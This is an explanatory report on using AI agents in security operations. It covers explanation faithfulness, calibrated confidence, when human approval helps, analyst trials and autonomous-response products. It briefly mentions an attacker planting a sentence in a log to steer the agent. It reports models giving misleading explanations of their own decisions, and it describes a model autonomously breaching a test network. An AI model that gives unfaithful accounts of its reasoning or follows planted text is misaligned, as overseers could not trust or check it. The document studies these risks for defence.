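Causal models describe how an action leads to its results. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) starts from assumptions about which variables affect which others, then learns the strength of these effects while the agent trains. For the port, the explanation might be that isolation cuts the attacker's route to shared storage but also the cranes' route to their schedules. In a study with 120 people, causal explanations did better than two other kinds on how well people predicted the agent's behaviour, how satisfied they were and how much they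 trusted it. The study wasn't about network defence, and a causal explanation will mislead if the assumed causes are wrong.

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested which inputs mattered to their network-defence agents, partly by removing inputs. *CybORGView* presents an interactive display of a learned defender's behaviour. Claypoole examined the effects of two defenders' actions in the second CAGE challenge and found that certain important actions had no effect between 40 and 99 percent of the time. A chart of Shapley values could show why a defender chose one of those actions without showing that the action had no effect. An investigator needs to know the result of each action as well as the reason for it.

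### A language model's own account

A language model can explain its choice in clear prose, but it produces the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It has learned from many human explanations, so it can give a convincing reason for isolating server A regardless of what led to that choice. The agent might cite the renaming when the real cause was a sentence an attacker had planted in a log.

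Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually drove the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models often give convincing justifications for decisions that hidden biases or shortcuts caused. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain a prediction may change how it makes the prediction, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations produced this way.

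Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. If an observer predicts 80 percent of answers correctly without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation has provided 6 of the 20 points still available, or 30 percent of the possible gain. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the explanations provided 11 to 37 percent of the possible gain. They were also more useful than explanations by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

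But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models predicted the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving and killing four women. It let the vehicle continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An investigator who had only the first explanation would have misunderstood how the model decides.

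Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence conflicts. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. The share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, but they found no clear trend among commercial ones. They quote Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

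The port can use the editing test on its own agent. Suppose the agent says it would not have isolated server A if there had been a change record. Engineers can add a record to a copy of the case and rerun the agent several times, since its answers may vary. They can't do this while a supervisor is waiting, but they can test old cases before deciding how far to rely on the agent's reasons.

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) uses a language model only to write the report. A separate learned system estimates the stage of an attack and chooses a response. The language model receives that system's recorded evidence, and software splits the report into single claims and checks each against the record. If too few match, the model rewrites the report. In a test network, the share of supported claims rose from 68 to 92 percent.

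At that rate, a report with 25 claims would contain two unsupported ones on average. The measure also ignores omissions, so a report could score 100 percent without mentioning that a ship was at the quay. And if the learned system has misidentified the attack, an accurate report of its evidence will contain the same mistake. For a request like the sample, the port could have ordinary software fill in the times, probabilities and approvers, and use the language model only to summarise the evidence.

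### Showing confidence in a useful way

A confidence figure is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. When a system gives a 40 percent chance of an attack, about 40 of every 100 such cases should be attacks. If only 20 are attacks in the port's records, the display should show 20 percent. A language model's stated confidence needs the same check, because the model can write "95 percent" without having calculated that figure.

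Even a calibrated figure doesn't tell the approver what to do. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing it with a threshold based on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, so an analyst should send an alert for investigation if it has more than about a 9 percent chance of being an attack.

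They tested this in January 2026 on a public dataset of network traffic. The results for one of their two detection models were:

| Display | When the simulated analyst passed on an alert | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | At 50 percent or more | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence | At 70 percent or more | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
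| Calibrated confidence and cost threshold | At 9 percent or more | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The large saving comes from the decision rules Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed for how analysts would react to each display, since no person looked at any of them. Their third analyst always followed the recommendation. The third analyst's display also marked alerts between 45 and 55 percent as highly uncertain, with an instruction to pass them on. This instruction could not have affected the result, because all of those alerts were already above the 9 percent threshold. They planned a study with 40 students and practitioners but did not run it, so we don't know whether people would follow such a display.

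The formula is still useful for deciding what to show. The port has three responses to compare, so its display needs two thresholds. With the losses from the earlier comparison, the display could show a 40 percent chance of attack on a scale marked "block above 6" and "isolate above 47". The marks should move when a ship berths. The duty manager should help set them, since they depend on what an hour of crane time is worth.

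*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that, in simulated SOC work, the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could lead analysts to rely too much on the AI or persistently doubt it.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

An early trial in a working SOC found that analysts hardly used explanations of an AI system's output. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), added charts based on Shapley values to a malware detector used by a team of 11 analysts. The analysts opened the charts for only two of the eight alerts they promoted for further investigation. The charts were in a separate program, and the analysts already had other evidence that was easier to use. The trial found no improvement in decisions, but it had too few cases to be likely to detect one. The detector's maintainers were more interested,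 and all three whom the researchers interviewed wanted it to show its confidence.

In a larger experiment, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, asked 139 people with security knowledge to block malicious internet domains with an AI's help. Explanations did not improve their performance, and participants reported less trust in the AI after using the explanations. Their comments suggested that they applied their own criteria and became suspicious when the AI's were different. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, but here it didn't lead to better decisions.

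*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) found an improvement. In the study, 57 people with some experience of AI judged 20 alerts about attacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, another had a dashboard with Shapley values and counterfactuals, and the third could question a language model about the same information.

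| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Changed a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |

Someone who always agreed with the AI would have been right 70 percent of the time. The chat group did barely better than that, and the dashboard group only a little better. Much of the apparent benefit could therefore have come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. At the port, the fall from 57 to 11 percent matters most, because a supervisor must be able to refuse when the agent mistakes a migration for an attack.

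The kind of explanation may affect how accurately people judge alerts. Rajhans had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with four kinds of help. They were right 65 percent of the time with a confidence display, 71 percent with a written reason, 78 percent with a counterfactual and 82 percent with a confidence display that they could expand to read the reason. Counterfactuals took the longest and required the most mental effort. Novices tended to trust written reasons too much. These results don't contradict those of Roch and colleagues, because Rajhans compared explanations with each other and didn't test people without one. Each participant judged only four alerts with each kind of help, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

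Explanations can add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, because a fluent explanation makes the advice easier to accept. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people trusted deliberately misleading explanations more as tasks became harder, possibly because they were less confident in their ability to check. SOC staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucination.

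*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews earlier research and notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For server A, working out from the logs whether an attack is under way might take an hour, while trying to open a renamed file takes seconds. An explanation that points to the file therefore gives the supervisor a realistic way to disagree. With a chart of Shapley values, the supervisor could confirm that the chart is correct and still not know whether the renaming is an attack.

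Easy checks can still mislead if the agent selects only the evidence that supports its choice. The request should therefore include the strongest evidence against the action, such as a change record for a different server on the same night. The port could also have a second language model check the explanation, but false assurances might mislead that model too. Liu and Gao tested models that reviewed program code with notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. A false assurance that the code contained a safety check lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Instructions to be careful didn't reliably help. Checking each note separately against the code, then showing the model which notes were wrong, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false, though a second model gained less.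 At the port, reassuring statements in a request, such as "no ship is due" or "the standby server is working", should be looked up first.

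## When does human approval make a response safer?

Human approval makes a response safer only if it prevents more harm than the attacker does during the wait. The agent asked for approval to isolate server A at 02:26. While the supervisor read the request and the duty manager looked for a printed crane schedule, the ransomware went on encrypting files.

### The case for acting at once

An intruder who has broken into one machine usually wants to reach others, and security companies call the time this takes the breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reported that criminals' average breakout time in 2025 was 29 minutes. It said this was 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of the first access.

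Nobody can read a request, check it and answer in 27 seconds. Even CrowdStrike's average leaves little time for approval, since containment with human review took a median of 28.7 minutes in Canale's simulated company. CrowdStrike's figures cover only the intrusions it observed, and it benefits when customers want faster tools, but a few cases are enough to show that some intruders move faster than any approver.

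AI is helping attackers move faster. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, but they are faster, more persistent and cost less. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the agency expects fully autonomous attacks that leave defenders fewer chances to detect and respond.

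A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how capable such attackers could be. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a simulated company network without human help in all 12 runs, although the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had reported in April that the first model to complete an easier test, on a weakly defended network, succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

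AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave the model more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. A more important limit for this question is that no security team was watching or responding (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026), so the test doesn't measure how well any defender, human or AI, would have coped.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours per run, and even the fastest took over five, so the test isn't strong evidence about speed either. Those times would leave room to telephone for approval, if somebody noticed the intrusion early. The median cost of $168 may matter more, because an attacker who pays so little can attack many networks at once, or the same one repeatedly. If ten requests for approval reach one supervisor together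 and each takes three minutes to check, the supervisor decides the tenth after half an hour, which is longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time.

An immediate response can still reflect human judgement. The port's managers can put much of what they know into the dependency graph and the grant of authority beforehand, when they have time to debate it. A supervisor woken at 02:26 may add little to that except delay. The NCSC is also planning for faster defence. Computer Weekly reports that it envisages AI agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person to intervene.

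### The case for asking first

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't rely on such agents yet. His argument starts from a difference between attackers and defenders, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's software gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or fails. A defender often can't tell whether an action has worked, and takes it on live systems that the organisation needs. A bad firewall rule can stop a business, whereas a failed attack may do the attacker almost no harm.

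Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it. He suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these measures, the port has a much stronger case for automatically blocking one of server A's connections than for automatically isolating the server.

A person may also know something the system doesn't, such as that the administrators started the migration a day early without filing a change record, or that a crane is holding a dangerous load. An approver who sees only what the agent saw can't add such information, so the port should send the question to whoever is likely to have it. For server A, that may be an administrator or the duty manager rather than a security analyst.

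Accountability is a weaker reason for approving every action. Chismon notes that some board members see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". They do need someone to answer for the damage, but at the port the head of the SOC already answers for everything the agent does under its grant. A supervisor with three minutes and no way to check the request would take the blame without much control.

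Irreversible harm is a better reason to ask for human approval, but it can come from waiting as well as from acting, so the port has to compare the two risks. Isolating server A unnecessarily may make a ship miss its departure, while waiting for approval may give an intruder time to copy customs records.

### Acting or asking at the port

For a rough comparison using the losses assumed earlier, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the renaming is an attack. Isolating server A at once then has an expected loss of 20 + 10 × 0.6 = 26.

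Now suppose the system asks a reviewer who always gives the right answer. If the renaming is a migration, the reviewer refuses and the port loses nothing. If it is an attack, the port loses 30 as before, plus the damage done during the wait, d. The expected loss from asking is

0.6(30 + d) = 18 + 0.6d

This is less than 26 only if d is below 13.3. The earlier planning example assumed that ten more minutes of encryption would cost 15. At that rate, even a perfect reviewer is worth waiting for only if they answer within about nine minutes.

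Real reviewers make two kinds of mistake. Let r be the share of real attacks for which they wrongly refuse isolation, and f the share of migrations for which they wrongly approve it. If a refusal leaves a real attack to run its course, the port loses 100. For d = 5, a wait of just over three minutes, the expected loss is

21 + 39r + 8f

The 39 is the extra loss from a wrong refusal, 100 − 35 = 65, multiplied by the 0.6 chance of an attack. If the reviewer never approves a wrongful isolation, asking is better than acting at once only when r is below 5/39, or about 13 percent. A reviewer who approves everything has r = 0 and f = 1, which gives an expected loss of 29. This is worse than acting at once, because the review adds a delay and prevents no wrongful isolations.

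The longest worthwhile wait depends on how sure the system is and how much isolation would cost. If a wrongful isolation costs c and the probability of an attack is q, waiting for a perfect reviewer is better than isolating at once when

d < c(1 − q) ÷ q

With an empty quay, c is 5, and at q = 0.6 the port can wait only about two minutes. This supports the sample grant, which lets the agent isolate server A by itself at such times. In the sample request, a ship was at the quay, the block had already failed and the agent estimated a 90 percent chance of an attack. With c at 40, the limit is 4.4, so the supervisor and duty manager would have about three minutes in total.

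### Blocking while people decide

The port can also reduce the damage done during the wait. Suppose the system immediately blocks server A's connection to shared storage, at a loss of 3, and then asks for approval to isolate the server. The block stops the attack six times in ten, so the average damage during the wait falls from d to 0.4d. With a perfect reviewer, the expected loss is

3 + 0.6(30 + 0.4d) = 21 + 0.24d

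This stays below 26 until d reaches 20.8, so the port can wait almost 14 minutes instead of nine.

| Response, at q = 0.6 | Expected loss if d = 5 (about 3 minutes) | Expected loss if d = 15 (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | 26 | 26 |
| Ask, and isolate if it is an attack | 21 | 27 |
| Block, ask, and isolate if it is an attack | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Block, and isolate only if the block fails | 15 | 17.4 |

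The last row shows the two-step plan from the earlier planning example. It does the least harm because a successful block makes isolation unnecessary, but it relies on alerts that reveal every failed block. When the wait is short and the reviewer makes no mistakes, blocking before asking does slightly more harm than asking alone, because the block interrupts work.

The block is worth more when reviewers make mistakes, provided it stays in place until someone has evidence that the renaming is harmless. For d = 5, wrongly refusing isolation then raises the loss from 35 to 49 instead of to 100. Blocking and asking would be better than immediate isolation even if the reviewer wrongly refused isolation in up to 45 percent of real attacks. If a refusal also removed the block, that limit would fall to about 9 percent. The port should therefore make "don't isolate" and "remove the block" separate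 decisions.

### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

A randomised trial gives some idea of how often reviewers make such mistakes, though it concerned phishing emails. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent made by Microsoft, where Bono works. The agent reads emails that employees reported as suspicious, labels each one as malicious or not, and gives a short reason.

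Bono randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. A control group of 52 sorted emails without AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but weren't told that an AI had chosen it. The analysts could examine screenshots, attachments and web addresses, and their pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Each malicious email they recognised earned them four points, and each harmless one earned them a single point.

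The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some of its verdicts and replacing its reasons with plausible ones for the false verdicts. Each analyst received 25 emails, including one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the group that saw the verdicts that the agent was right about 80 percent of the time when it said "malicious" and 95 percent when it said "not malicious".

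| Emails, by the agent's verdict | Analysts' decision | With the AI's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| False "malicious" | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| False "not malicious" | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The agent did the most harm when it wrongly labeled attacks "not malicious". Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46 percent of the attacks, compared with 17 percent for the control group. When the agent correctly labeled an email harmless, its verdict raised the share of right answers from 65 to 86 percent.

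For false "malicious" verdicts, the difference between 54 and 48 percent was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the analysts were not rubber-stamping these verdicts, noting that they spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But each analyst saw only one such mistake, and each group had just over 50 people. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 25, so the trial leaves open whether a false "malicious" verdict makes analysts more likely to make the same mistake.

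Bono calculated what would happen if the agent closed every email it considered harmless and analysts reviewed only the rest, which is how the product normally works. Analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as the control group, or 3.1 times as many if 20 percent of emails were malicious and the agent made mistakes at the rates in the trial. In both cases, about 83 percent of the gain came from removing the harmless emails and 17 percent from the agent's verdicts and reasons.

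Closing those emails also improved accuracy in most respects. With an agent that made mistakes, analysts' "malicious" decisions were right 88 percent of the time, up from 42 percent. Analysts found 70 percent of the malicious emails, compared with 79 percent without AI, but this difference was not significant.

### Two readings of the same result

Bono sees the 46 percent as a reason to have people review fewer emails. He argues that if analysts usually agree when the agent classifies an email as harmless, showing it to them has little benefit, and their time is better spent on the emails it classifies as malicious.

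The same figure means that analysts caught 54 percent of the attacks the agent had missed. If the agent closes those emails by itself, nobody catches these attacks. Suppose the agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious emails. Analysts would find about 70 of the 100 if they reviewed only its "malicious" verdicts and about 81 if they reviewed everything, but finding the extra 11 would mean reading several hundred more emails. Bono's conclusion is reasonable for an overloaded phishing queue, but for an alert about server A, one missed attack could do far more harm than the time lost to extra reading.

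It is also unclear how much of the 46 percent was automation bias. The analysts had good reason to trust a verdict that they knew was right 95 percent of the time. Under the trial's scoring, an analyst who started from that figure should have called an email malicious only if the evidence they found was nearly five times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one. The order of the emails may also have mattered, because the group with verdicts always saw the falsely cleared email among the last 20, surrounded by harmless ones, whereas the control group saw its emails in random order. Bono doesn't publish the same comparison for the group that saw the sorted queue without verdicts, although it would have helped to separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order.

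Earlier research summarised by Liu and Gao distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A supervisor who approves an unnecessary isolation makes the first kind of error, while an analyst who accepts that server A's ransomware is a migration makes the second, which is where the trial found clear evidence of harm. An approval step for containment doesn't prevent omissions, because the agent doesn't request approval when it detects no attack. To catch them, the port would need people to check a sample of the alerts that the agent dismisses.

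### From emails to containment

In the trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict rejected 12 percent of its correct accusations and accepted 54 percent of its false ones. These rates may not apply to the port, but if its supervisor made errors as often, asking for approval would have an expected loss of 21 + 39 × 0.12 + 8 × 0.54, or 30, and the port would do better to isolate server A at once.

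The figures don't apply directly to the port's supervisor. The false accusations came from only five harmless emails, which even the control group misjudged almost half the time. The analysts also worked outside Microsoft and judged emails from files alone. The supervisor can telephone the administrators or open a renamed file, and should do better in those respects.

Other differences could make the supervisor do worse. An intruder on server A may delete evidence or move to another machine while the supervisor decides, whereas an email doesn't change while someone reads it. The analysts knew they were in a test and would lose only a few points for a mistake, but a supervisor who fears stopping the cranes may refuse a justified isolation. The trial also included only 25 emails, too few to show how people behave after months of agreeing with a system that is usually right.

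The port can measure r and f itself with practice requests, some based on old attacks and others on old migrations. If a supervisor approves all 22 practice isolations based on old attacks, the port can be 95 percent confident that r is below about 13 percent. Staff should know that some requests are practice but not which ones, and approving a practice request must not affect the live network.

### Before, during or after the action

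Requiring approval before action gives people the most control, but it works badly if nobody answers. Suppose the reviewer is always right but answers in time in only a fraction *a* of cases. In the other cases, the system does nothing and the port loses an average of 60. For *d* = 5, the expected loss is 21*a* + 60(1 − *a*). This is less than the 26 from immediate isolation only if the reviewer answers in time in more than about 87 percent of cases.

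With a veto period, the system announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone objects. TNO's countdown before restarting a component works this way. At the port, an unanswered notice would delay isolation but not prevent it, so the loss would be 29 instead of 60. A veto period is therefore better than immediate isolation if someone answers at least 38 percent of the time. The port could estimate this share from drills, as SecODD does for its intervention probability. If supervisors answered 55 percent of night-time requests, the expected loss would be 38.6 with prior approval and 24.6 with a veto period.

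Under a veto period, silence counts as consent, so an intruder who wants to stop the cranes could fake an attack when nobody is likely to object. The port should therefore use a veto period only for actions that it would choose if it had nobody to ask. Isolation meets that test at q = 0.6 but not at q = 0.4, where blocking the connection has a lower expected loss.

Reviewing the action afterwards avoids the wait. The agent isolates server A, and a person checks soon after and reconnects it if the isolation was a mistake. Let x be the port's loss from a wrongful isolation before the server is working again. The expected loss is 18 + 0.4x, compared with 18 + 0.6d for asking a perfect reviewer first. Acting first is better if x is less than 1.5d, or 7.5 when d is 5. This would nearly always be true for an office laptop. It would be true for server A if staff could restore it before the crane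 crews ran out of work.

The review has to be quick and cover each action. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports the agency's concern that an agent's speed makes problems harder for people to spot. A weekly report might help the port improve the grant, but it would come too late to limit x.

### Two approvers, and deciding before seeing the answer

Requiring two approvals reduces wrongful isolations but increases wrongful refusals, because either person can say no. Suppose each approver wrongly refuses isolation in 5 percent of real attacks and wrongly approves it in 30 percent of migrations, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would wrongly refuse it in 9.75 percent of attacks and wrongly approve it in 9 percent of migrations. At q = 0.6 and d = 5, the expected loss is about 25.4 with one approver and 25.5 with two, even if the second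 adds no delay.

The second approver becomes useful when isolation is more disruptive. If a ship is at the quay and a block is impossible, a wrongful isolation causes a loss of 40. The expected loss then falls from 39.2 with one approver to 37.1 with two, as long as the second adds less than about two and a half minutes.

Those figures depend on the approvers judging independently. If the duty manager sees the supervisor's approval and assumes the supervisor checked everything, the second approval may add no protection. The port can reduce this risk by asking them different questions at the same time. The supervisor would judge whether the files are encrypted, and the duty manager would judge whether the cranes can work without server A.

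People can also decide before they see the AI's answer, which earlier research found reduces over-reliance, according to Liu and Gao. At the port, the supervisor could open a few renamed files and choose "attack", "migration" or "can't tell" before the screen showed the agent's conclusion. The check might take 30 seconds. In a real attack, that delay would lead to less than one additional loss at the assumed rate.

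Having supervisors record an answer before they see the agent's conclusion isn't a complete remedy. In the drone study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants recorded a first answer before they received the AI's help, yet those who could chat with it usually gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. A supervisor can also guess the agent's conclusion from the request itself, because the agent rarely asks to isolate a server it considers healthy. The port could make this harder by mixing in cases the agent thinks are harmless. It could also call in a second person when the supervisor's first answer differs from the agent's conclusion, so that changing their mind isn't the supervisor's easiest option.

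### Tired and absent reviewers

A supervisor who has correctly approved 99 requests has good reason to expect the next one to be right and may stop checking, a problem called approval fatigue. Liu and Gao note that frequent false alarms, by contrast, often lead people to stop using a system. In both cases, the supervisor's answer no longer depends much on the evidence in the request.

The human-review version of Canale's simulated company needed 76 reviews a day, which would take almost four hours at three minutes each. To reduce this load, the port should ask for approval only when a person is likely to know something the system doesn't and can answer before the delay does too much harm. The sample grant already lets the system isolate laptops without approval, which leaves people more attention for decisions about server A.

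Grouping related requests also saves time, since ten alerts about one intruder may need only one investigation. But a supervisor who can only accept or reject the whole group may approve ten steps without noticing that one would stop the cranes. The supervisor should decide separately on each step that affects an important service.

An intruder can choose to attack at night or on a public holiday, so the port must decide in advance what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. The request could go to a deputy after two minutes, by a channel that doesn't depend on the network under attack. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the agent should take the best response its grant allows without approval. When a ship is at the quay, that response is to block server A's connection.

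The rule for unanswered requests also determines how much it is worth paying someone to be on call. Suppose an on-call rota raises the share of night-time requests answered from 55 to 95 percent. The rota lowers the expected loss per incident by 15.6 if unanswered requests lapse, but by only 3.2 if the port uses a veto period.

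## What has happened when responses ran automatically on live networks?

Many organisations already own products that stop attacks from spreading without waiting for human approval. Microsoft includes automatic attack disruption in Defender, its security software for computers, accounts and email. Darktrace sells Autonomous Response, which watches network traffic. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking* announced an agent that suspends stolen Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. These companies have had to settle many of the questions that the port faces over server A, but nearly all the published results come from the companies themselves.

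### What three products do unasked

| | Microsoft | Darktrace | Blackpoint Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signals from several sources that together indicate an attack with high confidence | Unusual network activity | Suspicious logins, mailbox rules and similar signs, above a confidence threshold |
| Actions | Cut off a device or network address; disable or restrict an account | Block one kind of connection, allow only normal behaviour, or quarantine the device | Suspend the account, end its sessions and force a new password |
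| Exclusions | Accounts, device groups and addresses that the customer lists | The customer can limit it to certain devices, times or events | None in the announcement |
| Undoing an action | Staff release the device or re-enable the account; isolation also ends by itself | In one published case, the block would have ended after an hour | No steps in the announcement |

trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* describes two ways Defender can cut off a machine. In "device contain", other machines running Defender refuse to communicate with the suspect one. In "isolate device", a preview feature since May 2026, software on the suspect machine blocks almost all of its traffic. Automatic isolation works only on users' workstations, so it could not isolate server A. But containment can apply to servers, and if the crane crews' computers run Defender, containing server A could still cut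 them off from their schedules.

According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, Microsoft at first kept automatic disruption away from important systems because a mistaken isolation would significantly disrupt a customer's operations. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) explains that Defender can now respond on certain critical servers without isolating them. It blocks only the network functions that an attacker is using and keeps the essential ones running. These servers include domain controllers, which check logins on a Windows network.

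Defender classifies assets by role and criticality (Fenigshtein, 2025, *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*), but it still doesn't represent the customer's mission. Classification works fairly well for a domain controller, which does much the same job everywhere. However, it doesn't show that server A schedules cranes or that a ship has just berthed. It may even make a mistake more likely, because Microsoft treats weak signals as more significant on critical systems, where it expects little routine activity. An approved migration is rare enough that it could look suspicious there.

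The customer can exclude server A, although Microsoft advises against exclusions in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. To turn the whole feature off, a customer has to open a support case. Microsoft explains in its configuration guide that attack disruption still acts without approval on device groups set to "Semi - require approval for all folders", even though the name suggests that a person must approve every action. Only "no automated response" excludes a group, and it also stops automated investigation of those devices.

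Exclusions can also fail simply because nobody fills them in. In Palo Alto Networks' automation product, the policies that protect critical assets are on by default, but their asset lists start out empty.

Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* shows that undoing one of Defender's actions usually takes a click on the affected device or account, and that a central page records each action. If a laptop is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, according to trackr.live. The laptop could therefore lose its connection long after the evidence has changed. Other software can also reverse a correct response. Microsoft warns that a program that keeps all active employees' accounts enabled might re-enable one that Defender has just disabled.

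Darktrace doesn't describe a mission model either, but one of its actions protects some of the customer's work without one. It can restrict a device to behaviour that Darktrace considers normal for it or for similar devices. At the port, this might let server A keep sending schedules to the cranes while blocking its connections to unfamiliar machines. But it might also block important work that is unusual, such as an emergency procedure that the port uses once a year.

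Blackpoint's agent has a narrower job. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds*, it passes cases below its confidence threshold to a human analyst, and the company is still validating a version for computers. The announcement doesn't mention any way for the agent to tell a receptionist's account from that of the only manager on duty.

### How fast they act

Microsoft published a timeline of one attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. After two detection systems raised alerts, Microsoft Defender took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the workstation, 14 seconds to start isolating it and 12 seconds to finish, a total of 128 seconds. No analyst had to act, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity.

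The 128 seconds are well within the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports. But they start at the first alert, and according to Microsoft's timeline, the malicious file was opened sometime between 08:30 and 09:22. Microsoft also chose which incident to publish, so the case shows what Defender can do but isn't evidence of its usual performance.

Freitas and Gharib (2024) report results on a larger scale in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*. They work for Microsoft and built TITAN, a system that identifies risky entities from the links between them. They say TITAN increased the rate at which Microsoft's product disrupted incidents by 21 percent and cut the time to disruption by a factor of 1.9.

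Blackpoint Cyber (2026) reports containing an account in less than two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best. The company's *Attackers Move in Seconds Defenses Often Take Hours* attributes the average to data from its own SOC. Someone outside the company should check such figures, particularly because its two launch announcements describe the agent's training differently. One cites millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, and the other cites nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

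In a case Darktrace published, a customer was using Human Confirmation mode, so the product had to wait for a person to approve its response. Staff responded late to an infected device, probably because it was early morning and they weren't online. Darktrace says that fully automatic mode would have prevented the attack entirely by blocking the device's outgoing connections for an hour. The block would probably have helped, but the device would still have been infected when the hour ended, so the claim holds only if staff would have responded by then or the product would have blocked the device again.

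Some customers use human confirmation mode to test the product before trusting it. In an account published by Darktrace, AAA Washington, a motoring organisation, described itself as naturally risk-averse and said it began with human confirmation. Darktrace says many customers switch to fully autonomous mode within weeks. That would be too short a trial for a port with few serious incidents.

### How often they are wrong

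Microsoft says Defender maintains at least 99 percent confidence for containment actions, based on data from live use. It defines confidence as detector precision, so at least 99 of every 100 detections should be real attacks. Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually. Freitas and Gharib also report 99 percent precision, which they confirmed through customer feedback and manual expert review.

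These are good reasons to think that Defender doesn't often act when there is no attack, but the measurements all come from Microsoft and don't include a rate of false containment. Suppose Defender correctly detects ransomware at the port, then contains four infected machines and one healthy one. Containing the healthy machine would not lower the detector's precision, even if that machine was server A, because the detection was correct. The language models in Barnes's OpenSec tests often made this kind of mistake.

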